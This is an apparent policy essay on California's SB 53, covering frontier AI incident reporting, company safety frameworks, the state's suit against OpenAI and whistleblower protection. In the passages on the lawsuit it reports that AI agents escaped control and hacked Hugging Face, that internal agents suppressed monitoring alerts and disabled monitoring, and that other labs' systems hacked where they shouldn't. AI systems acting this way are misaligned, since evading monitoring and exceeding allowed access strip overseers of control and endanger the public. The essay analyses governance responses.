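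If companies have filed reports, the most useful details would be how many there were in each category, how long after discovery they arrived, and what Cal OES did with them. The act requires only anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents, so the agency could leave out its own response. With so few developers, it might also decide that even a count by category would reveal too much. Legislators could ask for a confidential briefing, since Cal OES is already allowed to send them the reports.

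Newsom's September order asked for recommendations on how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and in November his panel proposed wider reporting and, as CalMatters reported, a 48-hour deadline. OpenAI had already said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The wider definition matters far more than the shorter deadline. Under the present definitions, a 48-hour limit would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack, because on Cal OES's reading the attack never triggered the reporting deadline.

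Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the sorting of incident reports as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. An agency that receives hundreds of near-miss reports will need people who can tell a harmless software fault from the first sign of an attack, and the authority to act on what they find. Cal OES can forward a report today, but any further action depends on which agency receives it and what powers that agency has.

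## Whether published safety frameworks bind companies

A large frontier developer's published frontier AI framework should explain how it manages the risk of losing control of a model, and SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. This duty matters because a company that loses control of a model may never have to file an incident report. How much it restrains the developer depends on how specific its commitments are and how easily it can withdraw them.

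### From company policy to legal duty

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the list of topics a framework must cover. For example, the developer must explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it takes account of national and international standards. It doesn't have to set the thresholds at any particular level, so it could meet the requirement with one it never expects a model to cross.

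A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time without official approval. It must justify a material change within 30 days, but the act sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently justify dropping a test by writing that its competitors don't run it.

The 30 days run from the change, so a company could drop a test on 1 March, release a model without it on 3 March and tell the public on 31 March. Until then, the release would appear to violate the published framework, while the company would claim to have followed the version in force. The act doesn't clearly settle which version counts. The company would still be taking a risk, because leaving an old framework online while following a new one may mislead the public about its compliance.

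That would fall under the act's ban on false statements. Breaking a promise is a violation in its own right, but it is not automatically a false statement, since the company may have meant to keep the promise when it made it.

Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for either violation, and the maximum of one million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars, it is 0.002 percent. A company that skipped a promised test on four models might face four penalties, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company in a close race could easily decide that an earlier launch was worth more than four million dollars. It would probably worry less about the fine than about the publicity, or about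 other litigants using a finding that it broke its word.

### What the companies have promised

The best evidence on what frameworks contain comes from the same study, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored frameworks from twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see which sentence lowered it.

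Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
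| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling undermines the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a good framework. The gap is widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A company can appoint an executive responsible for risk without a scientific breakthrough, yet the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

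Enforcement depends mostly on how the promises are worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development. A company that says only that it "may consider" a pause keeps its promise even if it never considers one, so the Attorney General has no breach to prove. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

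The frameworks were also weak on loss of control. Companies typically described research they hoped to pursue rather than safeguards they would have in place. This weakness looks more serious after the events of 2026 than it did when the study appeared.

These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they looked more for the presence of a commitment than for its quality and that the scoring was partly subjective. The benchmark also came from earlier work by one of their co-authors. A careful company with a vague framework would score badly. A reader who cares mainly about outcomes might forgive that company, but one who cares mainly about accountability would find it harder, because nobody could show that the company had broken its word if it stopped being careful.

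The frameworks also predate SB 53's entry into force, so the study can't show the law's effect. If the 2026 versions were scored on the same criteria and proved more specific, that would be fairly good evidence that the law had helped, although the year's incidents and the EU code could also explain the change. But the frameworks may have become vaguer, because SB 53 exposes the company with the most precise promises to the most legal risk.

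### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies had been loosening their commitments before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened several commitments, or made them less specific, when revising their frameworks, without clearly explaining why. They wanted companies to publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment.

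The most prominent retreat came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor reported that version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company rebuilt the policy around roadmaps for future safety work and reports on its models' risks.

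Anthropic's pledge was valuable largely because it seemed to commit the company to stopping when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before any outsider could hold the company to it. A serious argument for the change is that if one cautious company stops while others continue, less cautious companies may end up with the most advanced models, and the world will be no safer. But competition was already an obvious problem in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge.

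SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the act, which it apparently wasn't. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Keeping two documents is lawful, and a company lawyer would probably recommend it. The company can make ambitious promises in the voluntary document without taking on new duties that the Attorney General could enforce, though it is still barred from misleading the public about catastrophic risk in either document.

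Publication had some value here because journalists could compare the old text with the new one and ask Anthropic to defend the difference, which they could not have done with an internal policy. SB 53 guarantees a similar comparison for the binding frameworks. This makes weakening a framework visible and slightly embarrassing, but no harder to do.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 involved OpenAI, which had not changed its framework. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated at launch as "High" for cybersecurity under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

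The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then skipped some of the safeguards its framework required at that level. According to Fortune's report on the complaint, those safeguards were meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. If the allegation was right, OpenAI broke SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect.

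OpenAI disputed this, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this second ability, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

In this dispute, publication allowed a small outside group to read the framework, read the report on the new model and make a specific accusation within days of the release. OpenAI had to answer with an interpretation of its own framework. But outsiders could not determine how independently the model could work, because OpenAI had run the relevant tests and chosen what to say about them.

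They couldn't settle the legal question either. In contract law, courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, which would favor the Midas Project. A court might be less willing to do so when the state is seeking a penalty, since a defendant should have fair notice of what the law forbids. If courts take the second view, a company will face less legal risk with an ambiguous framework than with a clear one.

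OpenAI also faced the complaint partly because it took the precaution of classifying the model at a higher risk level than the evidence strictly required. If it had waited for proof, it would not have needed the extra safeguards under its framework, and the Midas Project would have had a weaker case. A sensible enforcer would not want to discourage such caution, but it can't ignore a company that announces a higher risk level and then skips the protections that go with it.

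### The model reports in Europe

A European official would have been better able than the Midas Project to check OpenAI's answer. Under the EU code, a company must give the AI Office a detailed safety and security report on each model that poses systemic risk, normally by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and include its evaluation results and any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office also receives the company's framework, and it gets both documents without the redactions that SB 53 allows in public versions, except where national security law requires them.

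The public sees less, because a company that has signed the code must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires companies to publish their promises and their own short accounts of what they did, while in the EU most of the evidence goes to a few officials. The European arrangement seems better for preventing harm if those officials are competent and read the reports, but California's seems better for letting citizens judge the companies or the officials.

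A company's confidential report to the EU's AI Office would help show whether its public statements in California were true, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta would probably have to get the same facts from the company himself. The AI Office doesn't enforce California law, and the AI Act limits what it can do with confidential information.

The European Commission also has stronger powers than Bonta has under SB 53. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 20 billion dollars in revenue, the maximum would be 600 million dollars, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single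 violation.

The Commission had held these powers for less than four months when California sued OpenAI, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta filed his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, following an investigation he had opened after the Hugging Face attack. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The suit is the largest test so far of what a state can do with an AI company's public statements, but it doesn't appear to test SB 53.

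Its caption cites two other laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law covers public nuisances, which *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) explains as conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the main press accounts of the two claims mention SB 53.

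The case could still rest partly on SB 53. The ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of another statute, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies include OpenAI's published framework, the same facts might also violate SB 53. But the caption, the introduction and the coverage do not establish that Bonta is relying on the act.

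He had good reasons to look elsewhere, as the remedies show.

| Law | What the state has to prove | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A missing document or report, a breach of the framework, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance | Up to 1 million dollars per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Up to 2,500 dollars per violation, court orders, and the return of money |
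| Public nuisance law | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights | A court order to end the nuisance |

According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. SB 53 doesn't authorize Bonta to demand either measure. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he describes.

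The penalty is 2,500 dollars per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 400,000 dollars, less than half of the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But courts have counted far more violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications.

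#### How the state uses OpenAI's own words

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI has publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites the company's public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI gave these assurances while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped, which would make the assurances misleading.

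He uses OpenAI's later disclosures to connect the two. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cites the company's early October finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that the company had admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

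This strongly supports the accountability case for disclosure. Without public statements from OpenAI, Bonta could still have argued that its testing endangered the public, but he would have had little basis for accusing it of deception. The statements also gave him something to investigate before he had seen any internal documents.

However, this wasn't mainly due to SB 53. According to KPBS, OpenAI started disclosing the other incidents voluntarily. The complaint also says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that came from the company's admission to Bonta's office and is higher than anything it had told the public. International Business Times UK points out that these were self-reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

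Bonta also complains that he still lacks most of the evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Bonta says the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". If he is right, OpenAI used published material as a substitute for the internal records an investigator would most want to see. The state had to rely on its general subpoena power, and even that had not been enough by the time it sued.

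OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack, citing its detailed technical reports, the independent reports and its stronger safeguards. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The allegations are unproven, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

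Pusateri's complaint about being singled out deserves some weight, whatever a court decides about OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. If the company that publishes the most about its failures is sued first, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less. The October finding about disabled monitoring was useful to every developer with similar agents, and OpenAI may think harder before publishing another finding like it.

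SB 53 limits this retreat somewhat, because a company can't stop publishing a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. But OpenAI's voluntary reports contained much more than the law requires in those summaries. The state could reduce the problem by giving companies credit in court for prompt and full disclosure, while still treating a false assurance as a violation. Bonta's allegations of stonewalling suggest he would not think OpenAI deserved much credit.

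### Restaurants, mortgages and safety frameworks

Legislators required disclosure in many other industries long before AI, and researchers disagree about how well it has worked. The best-known critics, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails in fields from consumer credit to medical consent. It can fail because legislators choose the wrong information, companies present it unclearly, or ordinary people don't read it, understand it or use it to make a better decision.

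The last stage often fails. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the license agreement for at least a second. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think legislators keep requiring disclosure anyway because it seems cheap and offends almost nobody. It appeals to people who trust markets, because it leaves choices to buyers, and also to people who distrust companies, because it makes companies reveal something. The politics of SB 53 fit this description rather well.

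Their main objection is weaker when applied to the law itself. SB 53 doesn't depend on ordinary users reading the frameworks. A few dozen researchers, journalists and officials can read the documents for everyone else, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. These readers could still miss problems, since some of Anthropic's model reports run to more than 200 pages and an important test may be left out entirely.

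Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they compared 15 American disclosure policies and three international ones. They found that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's everyday decisions. Users have to notice the information and act on it, and the organization that disclosed it has to notice their response and change its behavior.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are their clearest example. Diners see a letter in the window before choosing where to eat, so a restaurant with a bad grade loses customers and has a reason to clean up. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had reduced hospitalizations for food poisoning by about 20 percent. But Daniel Ho and colleagues reexamined the evidence in 2019 and attributed the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures,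 so even in this standard success story, grades may have improved without making diners healthier.

Mortgage disclosure is a closer comparison with SB 53. Since 1975, American banks have had to disclose where they make home loans. Few borrowers studied the figures, but community groups used them to identify banks that neglected poor neighborhoods. The groups could then object when one of those banks sought a merger, because a separate law required regulators to consider its record of lending to the local community. Banks therefore had a strong reason to care what the figures showed.

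SB 53 has the first half of this arrangement, since experts read the frameworks and companies notice them. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies respond to public evaluations, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But these readers have much less leverage than the community groups had, because a developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model, even when a critic finds a gap in its framework.

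Safety frameworks are also harder to compare than the banks' figures, which were all of the same kind, or Los Angeles restaurant grades, which all used the same scale. Each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so two frameworks may not measure the same thing. SaferAI's scores partly fill this gap, but they grade the developers' promises rather than their models. The state could help by prescribing a common format for the results without dictating what the results should be.

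SB 53 lets developers describe their own safety practices, and no one routinely checks that the information is accurate. In Los Angeles, by contrast, health inspectors grade restaurants.

Because there is no leverage elsewhere, the companies' main reason to keep their promises is that Bonta might act. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's recent AI laws. But those laws cover much more than frontier models, and a lawsuit against one of the best-funded companies in the world will also take up the new staff's time.

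## Whether whistleblower rules protect the people who know

Bonta can act on a broken promise only if he learns about it. Employees can tell him what a company left out of its published documents, such as a safety test that a manager canceled.

People who judge rules by their outcomes value whistleblower protection because staff who test a model may notice a danger months before any outsider could. People who want accountability need witnesses who can establish what managers knew and when. But the protection helps neither group unless an employee decides to speak, and many employees of AI companies would be risking a well-paid job and a large shareholding.

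### The OpenAI agreements of 2024

The best-known case predates SB 53. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign an agreement never to disparage it. He refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that year that people who didn't sign would lose all their equity. According to the San Francisco Public Press, he added that the agreement barred those who signed from telling anyone they had done so. OpenAI backed down after journalists wrote about the terms.

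In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they protect reports of illegal conduct and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. If those channels failed, they wanted to be free to go public.

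Similar complaints continue in California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS. OpenAI's reply to reporters did not directly address this allegation, and no court has ruled on it. Some employees do speak up. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

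### What SB 53 offers a covered employee

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only "covered employees", whose work must involve the risk of critical safety incidents. This part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly than the reporting rules do. It adds thefts of model weights that lead only to damage or loss of property, and it applies to foundation models of any size. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could protect anyone who works on information security, since protecting the weights is part of their job. A court could instead limit the protection to a company's safety team, or to the few members who work on catastrophic risk.

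These employees may report violations of SB 53, and they may report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the Attorney General through an existing state hotline, to a "federal authority," or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list omits Cal OES, although it receives the companies' own incident reports. It also omits the press, even when the danger is imminent.

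SB 53 protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a danger or a violation, even if the employee turns out to be wrong.

Covered employees may report through a large developer's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that something is wrong. The company must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused, so directors can't easily claim later that nobody told them. But LawAI points out that an employee who uses the channel in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. The act doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the employee, which may be easy if the safety team is small.

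An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is harder to meet than the usual civil test of whether something is more likely than not.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the kind of dispute in which this rule would matter. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 shifts much of the burden of proof to the employer in such disputes, but it probably wouldn't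 have applied to this one, because child safety is mostly outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, such as keeping the employee in the job. The judge must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force even if the company appeals. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* praises the burden of proof and the temporary orders in an early draft of the bill, and the Legislature kept both.

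SB 53 is less clear about what the employee would win. It mentions attorney's fees but not back pay or damages, and Luskin expects further litigation over what courts can award. LawAI thinks the remedies in California's existing labor law, including damages, apply. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliating. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million applies to a large developer that fails to report an incident, but not to retaliation against the employee who revealed the failure.

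### A risk assessor, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a model used inside a company starts probing the control systems of a regional power grid. The company promised in its framework to hold an independent review after any such event, but a manager cancels it. A risk assessor, an engineer and a contractor all find out.

The risk assessor is clearly a covered employee. She can tell the Attorney General about the canceled review, because canceling it violates the framework. She can also report the danger itself, because an attack that caused a long blackout could foreseeably kill more than 50 people. If the company fires her a week later, the timing will help her show that her report contributed to the firing.

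The engineer makes models run faster and has no responsibility for risk, so he isn't a covered employee. But he can use an older, more general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). It protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency, or someone at the company who can deal with it, about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The canceled review violates SB 53, so he can report it to the Attorney General or even to Cal OES. SB 53 explicitly preserves this right.

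If the company had never promised a review, it might have broken no law, and neither statute would protect the engineer's warning, even though the danger to the power grid would be the same. His protection therefore depends partly on what the company chose to promise. A company that commits only to "consider" a review has fewer duties, so its staff have fewer violations to report.

Neither statute protects the contractor, who tests models for dangerous behavior, a job that AI companies often give to outsiders. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument.

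A former employee can still sue if the company fired him because of a report he made while he worked there. If he first speaks up after leaving, he has no job to lose, but the company may threaten to sue him or take back his shares. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, but doesn't make clear whether the ban helps someone who has already left. Even if it does, it wouldn't protect him if he spoke to journalists. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, so SB 53 might have done little for him.

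| Person | Reports that the company broke its framework | Warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessor | SB 53 and the general statute protect her | SB 53 protects her |
| Engineer with no risk duties | The general statute protects him | No protection under either law |
| Contractor | No protection, unless a court treats her as an employee | No protection, unless a court treats her as a covered employee |
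| Former employee who first speaks after leaving | Unclear | Unclear |

An engineer in New York could warn officials about the power grid with legal protection that a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco would lack. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower law for AI companies, and that law protects employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that this includes significant harm to even one person, and that New York also protects contractors.

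### How the Legislature narrowed the protection

SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill. The title of a March 2025 version covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version protected employees who disclosed a "critical risk" or misstatements about how a developer managed one. By the summer, a legislative analysis described protections for contractors too. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers.

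Most of these people lost their protection between 2 and 5 September, when amendments introduced the definition of a covered employee. Newsom's working group had recommended covering contractors and other third parties.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsors of SB 53, defended limiting who is protected, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies. He also took seriously companies' concern about losing trade secrets. But SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, and exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests, so an engineer who told the Attorney General about a danger would reveal nothing to a competitor. The concern about trade secrets is therefore a better reason not to protect reports to the press than to exclude engineers. Gandhi's concern about unfair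 use is stronger, since any employee who expects to lose their job has a reason to file a report first.

Two accountability groups that had supported earlier drafts regretted the change. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network said the organization found the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said SB 53 was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California would ever pass. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

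The newspaper overstates one of the limits, however, when it says SB 53 protects employees before harm occurs only if they predict a catastrophe. This seems to confuse two parts of the act. The definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires harm, helps determine who counts as a covered employee, but it doesn't limit what that employee can report. A covered employee can reveal that a transparency report is missing even if this has hurt nobody. Wiener was right when he told the newspaper he thought the law would protect people who raised concerns "before or after" harm occurred, though the article presents his answer as a sign that he didn't know his own bill.

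Rosenberg's complaint that a whistleblower needs "a crystal ball" is fairer, although the act requires reasonable cause, not proof. Suppose that in June 2026 a risk assessor at OpenAI had predicted exactly how its agents would break into Hugging Face. The attack seems to have caused far less than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, so this accurate warning might not have counted as reporting a catastrophic danger. A colleague who expected the agents to shut down hospitals would have had a stronger claim to protection. Employees therefore have a reason to describe the worst case they can plausibly defend, which could make their reports less useful to the officials who assess them.

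Luskin also objects that SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Her example is atomic bomb testing in Nevada, which was legal and killed people.

LawAI takes a more favorable view, mainly because the general statute protects any employee who reports a violation of the duties SB 53 created, such as the duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. An engineer who knows that a company's account of its own safety testing is false can now tell the state with legal protection, which LawAI believes was never possible before. This improves accountability even if a court reads "covered employee" narrowly.

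But LawAI also doubts that officials could do much about a reported danger that breaks no law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene. Bonta's public nuisance claim against OpenAI may offer another way to intervene, since it doesn't depend on a breach of SB 53. If the courts reject that claim, the risk assessor could report the danger as the law allows and still find that nobody has the power to stop the company.

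### Reporting to Brussels

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which could matter around San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger.

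Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report breaches of the law, so it would not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. This limit matters less in Europe than in California, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. A company that did nothing about the danger to the power grid would probably be breaking the law.

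In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

An engineer in San Francisco could use this channel, but anonymity would be his main safeguard, because he might have little legal protection if the company found out. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, which probably don't govern his employment. SB 53 doesn't include foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports, and California's general statute protects reports about violations of American law.

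The EU code helps a little. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. But these are examples rather than duties, and an employee couldn't sue a signatory for ignoring them.

### The federal bill

The bill that would do most for the engineer and the contractor, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still pending in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly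 to a specific danger to the public. Luskin points out that the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The remedies are also clearer than in SB 53. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill would also void agreements, permitted under SB 53, that force employees to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration. Arbitration usually keeps evidence out of public view, so this provision would matter particularly to people who want accountability.

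The bill has support from both parties, but it has been in committee since May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups signed a letter supporting it. Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and The Legal 500 still described it as pending in November.

Its best chance may be as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating the defense bill failed 50 to 46 in July because of disputes over Iran and military spending. By mid-November the two chambers had still not agreed on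 a final version, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In California, the panel whose recommendations Newsom released in November 2026 proposed that the state protect contractors and former employees.

### What moves people to report

The best evidence on who exposes corporate wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that polices such frauds. This supports the belief that insiders know things that official checks miss.

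In 82 percent of the cases in which the whistleblowing employee's name was public, that person claimed that the company had responded by firing them, pressuring them to quit or significantly changing their responsibilities.

Money seemed to make employees more willing to take this risk. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Much American health care fraud involves government money, and a federal law, the False Claims Act, lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of any money recovered. Health care may differ from other industries in other ways. The study found no sign that reputation or career rewards had a similar effect on employees.

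SB 53 pays whistleblowers nothing, and a reward based on a share of the penalty would be too small to matter. Even 30 percent of the act's maximum penalty for a violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A warning about a danger that broke no law would earn nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. The Legislature could pay a fixed reward for useful warnings, but someone would have to decide which ones were useful, and a warning that prevented a disaster might look like a false alarm.

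The finding about retaliation probably applies well to AI companies, because a manager can resent a warning whether or not it concerns a crime. The 17 percent figure applies less well. An accountant who finds a false invoice knows it is wrong and can hand a copy to a prosecutor. An engineer who thinks a model might attack a power grid is estimating a probability, and respected colleagues may disagree. He is more likely to doubt himself, and an official will find his warning harder to check. The fraud study also includes only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, usually after they had done damage, so it can't show how often insiders speak early enough to prevent harm.

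AI companies employ many people who took their jobs partly because they worry about the technology. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter had no prospect of a reward, and Kokotajlo was willing to give up a fortune. Employees like these may need less incentive to report a problem than an accountant does. They would still need someone to report to, and protection even if they are contractors or work on a team the rules don't cover.

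From January 2027, Bonta's office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report on the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. If there are very few, legislators won't know whether employees had little to report or were too frightened to speak. A confidential survey asking staff at the largest developers whether they had seen a serious danger, and whom they had told, would help legislators find out.

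## Whether disclosure leads to stronger rules or replaces them

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or former employees, but that may change because Newsom's November 2026 panel recommended protecting them. If California adopts this and the panel's other proposals, the gaps in SB 53 will look like the faults of a first attempt; otherwise, critics will have a good case that a weak law was passed instead of a better one.

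### Two predictions

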